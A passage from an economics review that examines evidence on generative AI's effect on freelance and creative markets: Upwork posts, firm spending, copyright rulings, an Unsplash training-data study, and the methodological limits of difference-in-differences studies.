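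Freelancers' own use of AI makes lost work harder to measure. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, points out that many freelancers use the same tools that clients can use instead of hiring them. If half of all writers use ChatGPT to take on twice as many contracts, the other half could lose all of theirs while the average number of contracts per writer stays the same. Chatbots also make it easy to write proposals, so a count of bids may overstate how much work freelancers are seriously offering to do. This would bias a comparison between occupations only if chatbots increased bidding more in some than in others.

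Demirci and colleagues criticise Hui and colleagues' study for survivorship bias, because people who left are missing from the sample. The criticism is fair, but it applies only to freelancers who closed their accounts or disappeared from Upwork's search. A writer who stopped working but left their profile online is still counted as having zero jobs. If ChatGPT led more writers than other freelancers to close their accounts or disappear from search, the true loss is larger than the estimate. Qiao and colleagues found that experienced translators seemed more likely than inexperienced ones to leave the market, so the missing people may include some who once earned a good deal.

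### Upwork posts since 2023

The four studies end in 2023, when language models were far less capable than they are now. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by employees of OpenAI and Upwork, gives the most detailed picture of what clients have wanted since then. Both companies have an interest in how the public sees AI's effect on freelancers, but they have data nobody else can get.

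They classified more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations by the type of freelance work they resembled. For each type of work, they calculated

AI intensity = (share of ChatGPT use in late 2025) / (share of Upwork posts in early 2023)

If people are replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, types of work with a high ratio should lose share on Upwork and those with a low ratio should gain it. This was true of 43 of the 63 types, compared with about half expected by chance. Content writing fits the pattern best. It made up about 14% of the ChatGPT conversations, and its posts on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as posts overall.

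The decline in writing also continued long after the first shock. Content writing made up 1.27% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026, down 0.57 percentage points from a year earlier, a loss of about 31% of its share. Video and animation rose from 8.6% to almost 10%. Web development, the occupation that had gained in Qiao and colleagues' study, lost the most percentage points, although mobile development gained slightly more than web development lost.

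These comparisons are descriptive because they have no comparison group of clients without ChatGPT. They also start in early 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so they miss the initial decline. Another 14 types of work lost share even though people used ChatGPT relatively little for them, so clients must have had other reasons to change what they ordered.

Upwork posts that involve AI have budgets about 52% larger than other posts of the same type in the same month, but hourly pay is only about 1.5% higher. AI-related hourly contracts involve 41% more hours in the first 90 days than other hourly contracts, so the larger budgets seem to reflect bigger projects. A copywriter who has lost blog-writing work may not have the skills for these jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites research by Teutloff and colleagues that found rising demand for skilled freelancers in work such as machine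 learning programming, but falling demand for novices in the same fields.

### Company payments to freelancers and AI developers

Payment records can show whether the same company spends less on freelancers and more on AI. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used data from Ramp, the business-expense company where he works. He selected firms that had paid freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022, then tracked their spending on those marketplaces and on OpenAI and Anthropic.

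Moretti (2026), in *What the jobs report won't show*, gives Ramp's later figures.

| Share of firms' total spending | Late 2021 | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance marketplaces | 0.66% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0% | 2.85% | 5.98% |

By early 2026, 58.5% of the businesses that had used freelancers in 2022 had stopped paying freelance marketplaces. AI may not be the reason, since many companies hire a freelancer for one project and never need another. One way to check is to see how many of the firms that used freelancers in 2018 had stopped by early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. AI would explain little of the 58.5% if half of those earlier firms had stopped, but it could explain a lot if only a fifth had.

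Stevens tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing firms that relied on freelancers to different degrees. The most reliant firms, which he describes as spending at least 75% of their total on freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, later cut that share by 15 percentage points relative to the least reliant firms. The share they spent on AI developers rose by 0.8 points. He concludes that these firms replaced each dollar of freelance work with about 3 cents of AI, although 0.8 divided by 15 gives about 5 cents. He estimates 30 cents for a moderately reliant group.

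The method has a serious flaw, because choosing firms whose marketplace share was unusually high makes a later fall likely even without AI. Suppose a new company spends $12,000 in the spring of 2022, including $9,000 on a freelancer who builds its website. A year later the website is finished, and the company spends its money on rent and advertising. Its marketplace share has fallen from 75% to zero for reasons unrelated to AI. Stevens acknowledges a related problem, that the most reliant firms' share was already significantly higher in late 2021 than in the quarters he uses as a baseline.

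If part of the fall in freelance spending has nothing to do with AI, the 3-cent figure is too low, because it divides AI spending by all the lost freelance spending, not just the part AI replaced. It also leaves out the time employees spend writing prompts and correcting drafts. But some of the AI spending has nothing to do with freelancers, which makes the figure too high. Marketplaces received only 0.66% of these firms' spending even in 2021, while AI developers received nine times as much in early 2026, so most of the AI spending must be for something other than work the firms used to buy on marketplaces.

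### Upwork's revenue

Upwork is still a large business. In the third quarter of 2026, clients spent $914 million through the company, which kept $186 million of that as revenue (Upwork, 2026). StockStory's *UPWK Q2 Deep Dive* (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue was $191.7 million, down 1.7% from a year earlier, and that Upwork cut its full-year forecast from $775 million to $740 million.

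A small fall in revenue can hide a much larger fall in simple writing jobs if clients spend more on complex projects, as Upwork says they are doing. Revenue therefore can't show how many writers have lost work, or whether those who lost simple jobs are getting the complex ones.

Upwork's managers blamed weak active client numbers partly on AI automation of simpler work and partly on changes in Google Search, according to StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork's Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). As with Shutterstock, some of the missing clients may still want to hire a person but no longer reach the site through Google. Data from Upwork on how often existing clients reorder each type of work could help separate the two effects, since those clients already know the site.

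## Whether training on a work adds to its losses

The market studies described so far estimate a creator's total loss to generative AI, S₀ − S₂ in the notation introduced earlier. Training on her own work accounts for S₁ − S₂ of that loss, where S₁ is what she would have sold if the developer had trained the same model without that work.

### One book or a thousand

Suppose that 1,000 romance novels are on sale and a developer trains a model on n of them. People use the model to generate competing romances, which take

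10,000 × n/(n + 100)

sales a month from the human-written novels. The formula is invented, but it has a realistic feature: each extra training book improves the model less than the one before.

| Novels in the training data | Monthly sales lost by all human authors |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,091 |
| 999 | 9,090 |
| 500 | 8,333 |
| 0 | 0 |

Leaving one novel out of training saves about 0.8 of a sale a month. The savings from leaving out each of the 1,000 novels separately add up to 827 sales, but leaving out all of them at once saves 9,091. Measured one at a time, the books seem to cause only 9% of the harm they cause together.

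An individual author gains even less from having her novel left out. The 0.8 of a sale is shared among all 1,000 novels, so she would get back less than a thousandth of a sale. She loses about nine sales a month, almost entirely because of training on other people's books.

Harms measured separately for each work can also add up to more than the total harm. Liang and Lu propose treating an output as infringing on a work if the model could not have generated it without that work. Suppose a generator can produce any blend of two works. Every blend needs both works, so removing either one eliminates all the blends, and adding the two losses counts each blend twice. But under the same rule, a generated romance that needs a large body of romance novels, though no particular one, infringes on none of them.

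Meta made a similar point when thirteen authors sued it. Its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) argues that any individual book contributes so little to a model's performance that it has no measurable value as training data. Yet according to the ruling in that case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta's staff thought books were the best training material available, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Both can be true, because a thousand books can be valuable together even if losing any one of them would hardly matter to the developer.

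One author's books matter far more when someone fine-tunes a model on them, as in the fifty-author experiment. They may also matter more if nothing else in the training data resembles them.

### What a good test would need

An ideal experiment would leave a random half of all books out of a model's training data and compare sales of the two halves once people were using the model. Because chance decided which books to include, the two halves would be about equally popular. Without random selection, popular books would probably be over-represented in the training data, because copies of them are easier to find. Their sales also tend to start higher and fall faster than those of other books, and a researcher could mistake that faster fall for an effect of training.

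Even the ideal experiment would only measure the extra harm to a book from its own inclusion in the training data. In the romance example, generated novels compete with all 1,000 human ones. If the developer trained on 500 of them, those 500 would lose as many sales as the other 500, and the experiment would find no effect even though the market was losing 8,333 sales a month. To measure how training on the genre affects its sales, a developer would have to train one model with romance novels and another without them, then offer each in a separate market.

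A study could compare sales of books in Books3, a collection that Meta used to train the first two versions of its Llama language model, with sales of books outside it. No such study appears to have been published. It would have to account for differences in popularity, because people who assemble unauthorised collections probably favour books that many readers want. It would also be hard to find books that Meta had not used. Meta later downloaded other "shadow libraries", which offer free copies of books regardless of copyright, so a book missing from Books3 could still have reached a later model.

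### Book sales after the release of Llama 3

In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert, the economist Michael Sinkinson, provided the closest thing to a sales test by studying the period around Llama 3's release in April 2024. According to the ruling, he found no discernible effect on sales of the thirteen authors' books, or of other books in Llama's training data, at least in the short term. If the release did not reduce these books' sales at all, training on them can't have added to their losses through that model.

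But the ruling's summary gives no effect size or margin of error, so the true effect could be zero or just too small to detect. An author's sales can change sharply because of a new paperback or a film. Suppose that such events typically raise or lower each author's sales by 40% between two periods. The average for thirteen authors would then have a standard error of 40%/√13, or about 11%, and a study of those authors alone would fail to detect a true 20% loss more than half the time.

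Including many other books would make the estimate more precise, but a few months is still not long for people to generate, publish and sell competing books with a new model. People could also already use ChatGPT, so Llama 3's release added one more model to a market that had several. The finding is therefore reasonable evidence against a large, immediate loss from Llama 3, but weak evidence about the long-run effect of training on books.

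The authors offered no sales analysis of their own. According to Meta, their economist admitted in testimony that he knew of no book generated with a Meta model.

### Photographers whose pictures entered an AI dataset

Unsplash, a site where most photographers let anyone use their pictures for free, provides the nearest thing to random inclusion. In August 2020, it released a dataset covering 25,000 nature photographs, which companies could use to train commercial AI. The dataset contained keywords and other information about the pictures, and users could download the image files separately. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, obtained the database query that Unsplash had used to choose the pictures. It selected 25,000 that editors had featured and that software had labelled as nature with more than 90% confidence. The query didn't specify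 an order, so the choice among eligible pictures was largely arbitrary.

Peukert and colleagues compared 8,298 photographers who had at least one picture in the dataset with 3,754 who had eligible pictures but none in it. Relative to the second group, the included photographers later uploaded 1.11 fewer pictures a month, a drop equal to 38% of their earlier average of 2.90. The estimated reduction was 34% before August 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out, and 49% afterwards. Among 1,084 photographers whose Instagram posts the researchers could follow, inclusion had no detectable effect on posting there.

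Even when pictures are chosen almost at random, photographers with more eligible pictures are more likely to be included, so the included and excluded photographers are not comparable. If each eligible picture had a 50% chance of being chosen, a photographer with one would have a 50% chance of being included, and a photographer with five would have a 97% chance. The included photographers had in fact been uploading about three times as many pictures as the others.

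The main estimate subtracts one group's absolute change from the other's, so it can be misleading when the groups start at different upload rates. If everyone gradually lost interest in Unsplash and uploaded half as much, the included photographers would drop from 2.9 pictures a month to 1.45, and the others from about one to about 0.5. The estimated effect would be −0.95 even if nobody had reacted to the dataset.

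Something like this may have happened. The paper's averages imply that the two groups' combined uploads fell by more than half after June 2020. In a rough reconstruction, monthly uploads fell by 57%, to about 1.2, for the included photographers and by 55%, to about 0.45, for the others. The reconstruction relies on a rounded figure for the comparison group, and a slightly different figure would be consistent with a real effect of 10% or 15%. Peukert and colleagues report that a Poisson regression, which compares proportional changes, broadly supports their result but is sensitive to very active users. Inclusion may have discouraged some photographers, but the 38% estimate is probably too high.

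Even a reliable estimate would measure how creators responded to the use of their work, not how much demand for it fell. Most of the pictures were free, and the public had no capable image generator for most of the first two years. Photographers who cut back in 2021 may have been objecting to the dataset or worrying about future competition, but they weren't yet losing customers to AI.

Unsplash also counts downloads, so researchers could compare demand for eligible pictures inside and outside the dataset. This would largely avoid the difference between the two groups of photographers. But it would measure the effect of training only if a popular generator had trained on the included pictures and not on the others. That seems unlikely, because the other pictures are easy to download too.

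### What courts have asked authors to prove

Two judges in the same federal court in California disagreed about market dilution in rulings issued within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit over the training of the Claude models, Judge William Alsup compared training with teaching schoolchildren to write well, which could also lead to an explosion of competing works. He held that copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model lets one person produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity.

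Chhabria expected authors to win many cases on dilution, but ruled for Meta in this one, where the authors had relied on two other kinds of harm. They said Llama could reproduce their text, but neither side's expert got it to produce more than 50 words from any of their books. They also said Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria considered this circular, since any unpaid copying deprives the owner of a possible fee, and a court must first decide whether the copier owed one.

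The authors barely mentioned dilution. The Copyright Office had accepted dilution as a possible harm in its report of 9 May 2025, and the authors told the court about the report three days later in *Plaintiffs' Statement of Supplemental Authority* (2025). But the report could not replace evidence about their own sales. Chhabria listed four questions they had left unanswered. Later research has made some progress on the first three.

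| Chhabria's question | Evidence since then |
|---|---|
| Can Llama generate competing books? | Language models can, but the Amazon studies don't identify which model wrote each book |
| Do those books compete with the plaintiffs' books? | Generated novels sell in the same genres as self-published human ones, but there is little evidence on memoirs or literary fiction |
| How does the competition affect sales? | Revenue per new novel with no detected AI text fell in seven of eight genres, but no unaffected genre is available for comparison |
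| Would the harm be smaller if developers couldn't copy the books? | No direct evidence from sales |

Chakrabarty and colleagues present their study of self-published novels as evidence on the third question, arguing that generated books took revenue from human-written ones through volume, without competing on quality. If they are right, the fourth question becomes harder for authors to answer, because a model trained only on books whose copyright has expired might write worse novels but could still flood the market with them. Chhabria acknowledged this possibility but thought training on copyrighted books would usually make a model better at producing competitors. The rare phrases that bestsellers share with earlier books don't settle whether training on those books added to their losses.

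The burden of proof also affected the result. Fair use is a defence, so Meta had to show that its copying was fair. But once Meta had presented Sinkinson's finding, the authors needed evidence against it, and they had none. A study that finds no effect can therefore help a defendant win even if it could easily have missed a moderate loss.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that ROSS Intelligence did not make fair use of case summaries from the legal research service Westlaw when it trained a rival search tool on them. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't decide whether dilution counts. The counterfactual is also much simpler here, because a single company owned the summaries and competed with ROSS for the same customers. The natural comparison is therefore with a tool trained on none of the summaries.

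Authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York have tried to introduce newer evidence. According to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026), Judge Sidney Stein excluded a supplemental report by their expert, Michael Lasinski, and barred them from relying on a study of market dilution, in a one-paragraph order on 6 October. Judges can exclude supplemental reports for procedural reasons such as lateness, so the order is not good evidence that the study was wrong.

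### Lawful competition and unlicensed copying

An author may lawfully read a hundred thrillers and write a better one, no matter how many sales the others lose. Meta argued that the same rule should apply to generated works, because creating a competitor is legally different from creating a substitute for a particular book. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues in a music publishers' case against Anthropic that dilution is not a harm copyright law recognises.

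Authors Alliance has made a similar argument in the OpenAI case. In Kang (2026), *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, the group warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A court that accepted dilution might also have to consider it, for example, when a writing school copied novels for students who then published hundreds of their own.

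The law professor Matthew Sag objects that individual rights are a poor fit for a collective harm. The romance example supports this objection, because each copyright covers one book and almost none of the harm depends on any one book. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he still allows that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as a harm in some circumstances.

Chhabria answered that copying may be what makes the competition possible. Meta had cited cases in which courts allowed a company to copy software to build a competing product, such as a system that could run Sony's games. Chhabria pointed out that those competitors did not benefit from the creative expression in what they copied, whereas a language model writes better because it trained on well-written books. If that improvement leads readers to buy generated novels they would otherwise have ignored,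 the resulting losses come partly from the copying and not just from ordinary competition.

Some generated books would have competed with human-written ones even if developers had trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright works, but training on other books may have added to the competition and the resulting losses. How much it added depends on whether the actual model is compared with one trained without one particular book or with one trained without any copyrighted books. Sales data can't show which comparison the law should use.

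The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in the OpenAI case that a real market for training licences now exists and that its loss should count as harm. Under this theory, an author wouldn't need to prove any lost book sales, but would still have to overcome Chhabria's objection that the theory is circular.

### Paying creators can increase displacement

A developer who loses in court may pay for the books instead of removing them. Chhabria expected this to be the usual outcome. A licensed model trained on the same books would generate the same competing novels, so authors would lose as many sales as before but receive a fee.

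Luo and colleagues show that on some platforms, payment could even increase the lost sales. They model a site with two creators, H and L, and customers whose tastes range evenly between the two creators' styles. Each customer can buy a picture from H or L, generate one that matches their taste exactly, or buy nothing. The site sets one price for the creators' pictures and another for generated ones. Each creator receives a fixed share of their own sales and has a cost of staying on the site. If a creator leaves, the site can no longer train on their work.

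The table applies the paper's formulas to the paper's example, in which quality is 0.7 for H and 0.4 for L, and creators receive 30% of sales. When the site pays for training data, it also gives creators 30% of AI revenue, split equally among them. The income figures do not subtract the cost of staying on the site.

| Per 1,000 customers | No AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
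| Price of creators' pictures | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of generated pictures | – | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Pictures sold by H | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Pictures sold by L | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Generated pictures sold | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| H's income | 35 | 37 | 90 |
| L's income | 10 | 5 | 76 |

Without payment for data, L stays only if income from selling pictures covers the cost of being on the site. The site needs L's data to make its AI attractive, so it keeps the price of creators' pictures low enough for L to sell 49 and just break even. With payment, L's share of AI revenue more than covers the cost, so the site no longer needs to protect L's sales. It raises the price of creators' pictures, which pushes more customers towards the AI. L then sells no pictures but earns about 15 times as much as it did without payment for data.

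The AI is equally good and costs the same in both cases, so the extra displacement comes entirely from the higher price of creators' pictures. In this example, customers' total gain from buying pictures falls by about 95%. The site also earns less than it would without paying for data, so it would pay only if a law or court required it. The combined gain to customers, creators and the site still rises, because more customers get pictures that match their tastes.

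This result depends on several assumptions. The same company sells human and generated pictures and sets both prices, as a stock image site might. OpenAI doesn't set the price of novels, so the result can't be applied directly to its dispute with authors. Generated pictures also earn nothing without the creators' data, and customers can get exactly what they want from the AI without effort. If prompting takes enough effort, L sells pictures again. In the example, this happens when the effort cancels out about two-thirds of the value of a generated picture.

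The payment rule also affects whether L stays as a supplier of data. Under an equal split, L can stay even if its data barely improves the AI. If payment depends on how much each creator's work contributes, L may earn too little to stay.

For real training collections, the least realistic assumption is that the site has only two creators. When the site doesn't pay for data, it protects L's sales because losing L would noticeably damage the AI. A site with a million photographers has little reason to protect any one of them, whether or not it pays for data, and an equal share of the AI revenue might be worth very little. Photographers would have more bargaining power if they could withdraw a whole category of pictures together.

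## Weaknesses the causal studies share

Splitting a creator's loss between training and other causes is useful only if the estimate of the total loss is right. Most of the market estimates, apart from the experiment on Google's summaries, use difference-in-differences, and they tend to go wrong in the same ways.

### When AI also affects the comparison group

Let E_A be the effect of AI on the affected group and E_C its effect on the comparison group. If the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, the method estimates

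D = E_A − E_C

Researchers usually want to know E_A, but D equals E_A only when E_C is zero. Suppose generated pictures reduce sales of human-made pictures by 20 points in the category that allows generated ones.

| What happens to the comparison group | E_C | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −20 |
| It gains 5 points from diverted demand | +5 | −25 |
| It loses 10 points to AI | −10 | −10 |
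| Both | −5 | −15 |

Studies overestimate the loss when demand shifts to the comparison group, and underestimate it when AI directly reduces demand for that group. These errors can offset each other, so an estimate may be correct by chance.

AI probably affected the comparison groups in several of the studies. Comics on Pixiv and data entry on the freelance site, both used as comparisons, were somewhat exposed to AI, which makes the estimated losses too small. Liu and colleagues found that freelancers changed the kinds of work they bid for after ChatGPT's release. If some of them started bidding in the comparison markets, the estimated fall in bids in the exposed markets would be too large.

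A comparison group with different customers avoids diverted demand, but it is also less likely to follow the same trend. Zhang and colleagues used Reddit's sexually explicit communities for comparison, and cite earlier research showing that about 98% of participants in those communities do not appear in the others. People therefore seldom move between the two groups, but the groups could easily change for different reasons.

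### Why a relative effect is not a total

Anything that changes both groups by the same amount disappears from the estimate. Suppose a stock site sells 100 human-made pictures in each of two categories. Customers start generating their own pictures at home, and sales fall by 30 in each category. The site then admits generated pictures to one category, where sales of human-made pictures fall by another 5. The estimate is −35 − (−30) = −5, although the site has lost 65 of its 200 sales of human-made pictures.

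The opposite mistake is also possible. If 10 buyers switch from the first category to the second and nothing else changes, the estimate is −10 − 10 = −20, even though total sales are unchanged.

In the Reddit study, more than a quarter of the estimated gain comes from a decline in the comparison group. Average daily comments rose from 105.4 to 114.5 in communities eligible for Google's summaries and fell from 32.3 to 28.8 in the explicit communities used for comparison. The estimated gain of 12.6 comments, or 12.0%, is the rise of 9.2 plus the fall of 3.4. The rise alone is 8.7%. The other 3.3 points depend on the assumption that the eligible communities would also have lost 3.4 comments a day without the summaries.

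For the same reason, adding up relative effects from many markets does not give the effect on the whole economy. According to *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (2015), when a shock affects everyone, researchers generally cannot estimate economic models reliably from comparisons between people or markets alone. They also need a long record of the whole economy. ChatGPT is only four years old, and those years include the end of the pandemic boom and a sharp rise in interest rates.

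### Sixty million observations and two groups

Zhang and colleagues compared only two kinds of Reddit community before and after one date, using 60.7 million daily observations. More observations reduce the noise from individual communities, but not the noise from an event that affects every explicit community at once, such as a change in how Reddit recommends them.

Suppose that each side of a comparison contains k independent groups and n markets in total. Let s be the typical size of a shock that hits a whole group, and u the typical size of a shock to one market. The standard error of the estimate is then

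√(2s²/k + 2u²/n)

The table uses invented values of 5 for s and 50 for u.

| Independent groups on each side | Markets on each side | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 7.1 |
| 25 | 10,000 | 1.6 |

With one group on each side, more data cannot bring the standard error below 7.1, so the study could not reliably detect an effect of 10. Splitting the same 10,000 markets into 25 independent groups would solve most of the problem. Researchers with only two groups also cannot estimate s, because they see a single group-wide shock on each side and cannot separate it from the effect of AI.

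Zhang and colleagues' published standard error, 1.2 comments, is calculated as if each community were a separate piece of evidence. Goldberg and Lam have 58,912 observations, from 1,841 keywords followed for 32 months. Their margins of error account for chance events that affect one keyword for a long time or every keyword in one month, but not for events that affect all the ordinary keywords for a year, such as a long cut in advertising budgets.

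One way to test for this problem is to shuffle the exposure labels at random and see how often an equally large gap appears. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applied this test to American employment data. Employment of young workers relative to older workers had fallen by about 16% more in exposed industries than in others. A gap that large rarely appeared when the labels were shuffled across all industries (p = 0.002), but it appeared more often when they were shuffled only within broad sectors (p = 0.121). Much of the apparent certainty therefore came from differences between sectors, which may have had their own good and bad years. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test by shuffling labels among small freelance markets. Related markets, such as those for different kinds of blog writing, probably rise and fall together, so this test may also overstate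 the certainty of its result.

### What else changed in 2022 and 2023

Several events around ChatGPT's release could have affected one group more than the other. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, lists rising interest rates, excess hiring during the pandemic and remote work among the possible reasons for weaker employment in jobs exposed to AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

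Technology companies and start-ups are especially sensitive to interest rates, and they buy a lot of blog posts, apps and web design. Even without AI, they could have cut their orders for writing and software by more than other companies cut their orders for data entry. Technology layoffs could also have pushed skilled people into freelancing, increasing the number of bids for each job.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) examined American unemployment insurance records. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release, nearly the opposite of what one would expect if ChatGPT had caused the rise. The regression shows a large effect of exposure after the release, but the effect is no longer significant once exposed occupations are allowed to respond differently to interest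 rates.

The regression is less convincing than the timing because interest rates were near zero before the spring of 2022 and high for most of the period after ChatGPT's release, which makes their effects hard to separate from ChatGPT's. The early rise in unemployment risk is much harder to attribute to ChatGPT. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, found a similar pattern in job postings. Postings for more exposed occupations began to fall behind before 2022, with no clear further break afterwards.

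Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring in exposed jobs fell disproportionately. Both sides could be right, because a general decline in exposed occupations and a further decline among their youngest workers may have different causes.

The pandemic is a particular problem for the freelance studies because their baseline periods start between July 2021 and May 2022. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) found that more and less exposed occupations did not follow parallel trends before 2022. They diverged mostly in 2020 and 2021, when the more exposed occupations gained employment as professional work went remote. Freelance writing may have had a similar boom, and data from 2018 and 2019 would show how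 much of its later fall was a return to normal.

These explanations do not apply equally to all the evidence. Interest rates can't explain why one group in a randomised experiment clicked on fewer links than another, or why bookmarks on Pixiv fell further in franchises with more AI pictures. Wikipedia's search traffic fell after a launch in 2024, long after the first rate rises. The freelance studies are the most vulnerable, because their timing makes these explanations hardest to rule out and because freelancers' customers have budgets that depend on the economy.

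### "Before" and "after" are not clean periods

Choosing a single starting date is difficult because AI companies kept releasing new tools. Midjourney came out in July 2022, three months before NovelAI's image generator. Kim and colleagues justify using NovelAI's launch by showing that Pixiv users tagged 359,701 posts with NovelAI's name, compared with 11,617 for Midjourney and 10,577 for DALL-E. That makes the launch a reasonable starting date for anime pictures, but general design work has no equally clear date.

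If people were already using AI in the "before" period, the estimate omits any effect it had by then. Anticipation creates a similar problem. Frank and colleagues point out that employers hire partly based on what they expect AI to be able to do, so hiring could change before a tool can do the work.

Because new models keep being released, a study's estimate depends on when its data end. Suppose losses start at 2% in the first month and grow by two percentage points every month. A study covering the first five months would report an average loss of 6%, and one covering the first eight would report 9%, although the loss in the eighth month is 16%. Each average is correct for its period, but an average from 2023 does not measure the effect of a model released in 2026.

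### Exposure scores that depend on the scorer

Stock image sites and search engines have rules that determine which pictures or searches AI can affect. Freelance marketplaces usually don't, so researchers rely on exposure scores. Liu and colleagues used an exposure index to assign markets to groups, and Demirci and colleagues used one to support their choice of comparison group.

Researchers often ask a language model to produce these exposure scores, and different models disagree. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three models apply the same instructions to the same tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. The choice of model changed the estimated effect on individual workers by a factor of up to 2.4, and turned a significant negative effect on counties into an insignificant positive one. *Nine Raters, One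 Index* (2025) found that the share of jobs in Britain rated highly exposed ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model. That study uses each job's rank instead of its raw score, which removes disagreements about the overall level of exposure but not about the order of the jobs.

Another approach is to score exposure by the tasks people bring to a chatbot. Yin and Ogut (2026) show that these scores mix what AI can do with who uses the platform. If programmers make up a large share of a chatbot's users, programming will look highly exposed partly for that reason. Reweighting the users to match the American workforce shrank the estimated employment effects by 42% to 93%. Scores from one developer's consumer and business products gave effects with opposite signs.

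Errors in the exposure scores are not random, so they can bias the estimate in either direction, whereas purely random errors would usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Repeating an analysis with several sets of scores is an easy check, and Frank and colleagues found the same early deterioration with each alternative they tried. But agreement between scores does not rule out other causes, because all the scores tend to rate office work as exposed and construction as safe, and interest rates or remote work may also affect those jobs differently.

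### How much drift would overturn a result

A test of earlier trends is weak evidence when the data are noisy, because it can easily miss a real difference. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, propose asking how badly the assumption would have to fail to overturn the result. Leaving spillovers aside, they write

estimate = true effect + δ

where δ is the gap that would have opened between the groups without the event. Parallel trends means that δ is zero. Their method instead allows δ to be up to M times the largest divergence seen before the event.

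Suppose sales fall 12 points relative to the comparison group in the first month after a generator arrives, and the largest earlier monthly divergence was 4 points.

| M | Possible values of δ | Possible true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −12 |
| 1 | −4 to 4 | −16 to −8 |
| 2 | −8 to 8 | −20 to −4 |
| 3 | −12 to 12 | −24 to 0 |

The result holds until M reaches 3, which is called its breakdown value. The full method also allows for sampling error, which lowers the breakdown value. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that the range tends to widen when the earlier trends are uncertain. Noisy data therefore make a result look weaker, whereas in an ordinary test they make parallel trends easier to accept.

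The gap can grow over several months. The usual version of the method limits how much δ changes from one month to the next, so with M equal to 1, δ could reach 24 points by the sixth month. If the estimate for that month were also −12, the breakdown value would be only 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues report values of 0.30 for comments and 0.50 for the number of people commenting, and the Wikipedia study's values are 0.40 and 0.35. These are low, but one unusual month would not be enough to overturn either result. The groups would have to keep drifting apart in the same direction. A lasting change in readers' habits could cause that, so the results remain open to doubt.

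The hardest decision is which earlier months to use as a guide. The standard version uses the largest divergence, which might come from an unusual month in the pandemic. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) lets researchers give some earlier periods more weight than others. Neither version can estimate the size of a shock with no precedent, such as a wave of layoffs that happens to start at the same time as the event. The bounds also don't account for E_C, because spillovers are effects of the event.

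### Missing transactions and missing studies

A marketplace's records cover only activity on that marketplace. Kim and colleagues note that Pixiv artists can also earn money from Patreon subscriptions, requests on a site called Skeb and printed books sold elsewhere, so a fall in uploads does not necessarily mean a fall in income.

Selective publication can exaggerate the losses that a whole field reports. Suppose the true loss is 5%, every study has a standard error of five percentage points, and journals publish only statistically significant losses. Journals would publish about one study in six, and those studies would report an average loss of about 12.5%.

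Research on industrial robots suggests that publication bias is a real risk. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024), in *Assessing the impact of robots on employment and wages with meta-analysis*, compared 644 employment estimates from 33 studies, along with a smaller set of wage estimates, and found a bias towards publishing negative effects, especially on wages. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, found a strong bias towards publishing positive effects on productivity. Large job losses and large productivity gains both seem easier to publish than small effects.

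Each creative market has too few studies for a convincing test of this kind. Researchers also chose markets where replacement seemed likely, such as stock pictures and short writing jobs, so even if every study were accurate, their average would probably overstate the effect on creative work in general. Preregistration, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, at least makes it harder to choose an outcome after seeing the results.

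### What randomisation fixes

Random assignment makes δ zero on average, because interest rates and new model releases affect both groups alike. Agarwal and Sen also assigned hundreds of people separately, which avoids the problem of having only two independent groups.

Randomisation alone does not prevent spillovers. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Airbnb, in an experiment that raised guests' fees on some listings and lowered them on others. A guest put off by the higher fee might book a nearby listing with the lower one, and a simple comparison would count that booking as both a loss for the higher-fee listings and a gain for the lower-fee ones.

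To measure the bias, the researchers grouped similar listings into clusters. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned fees to each listing separately, and in the rest they gave the whole cluster the same fee. Comparing the two designs showed that 32.6% of the listing-by-listing estimate came from spillovers. The researchers call this a lower bound because guests could still switch between clusters.

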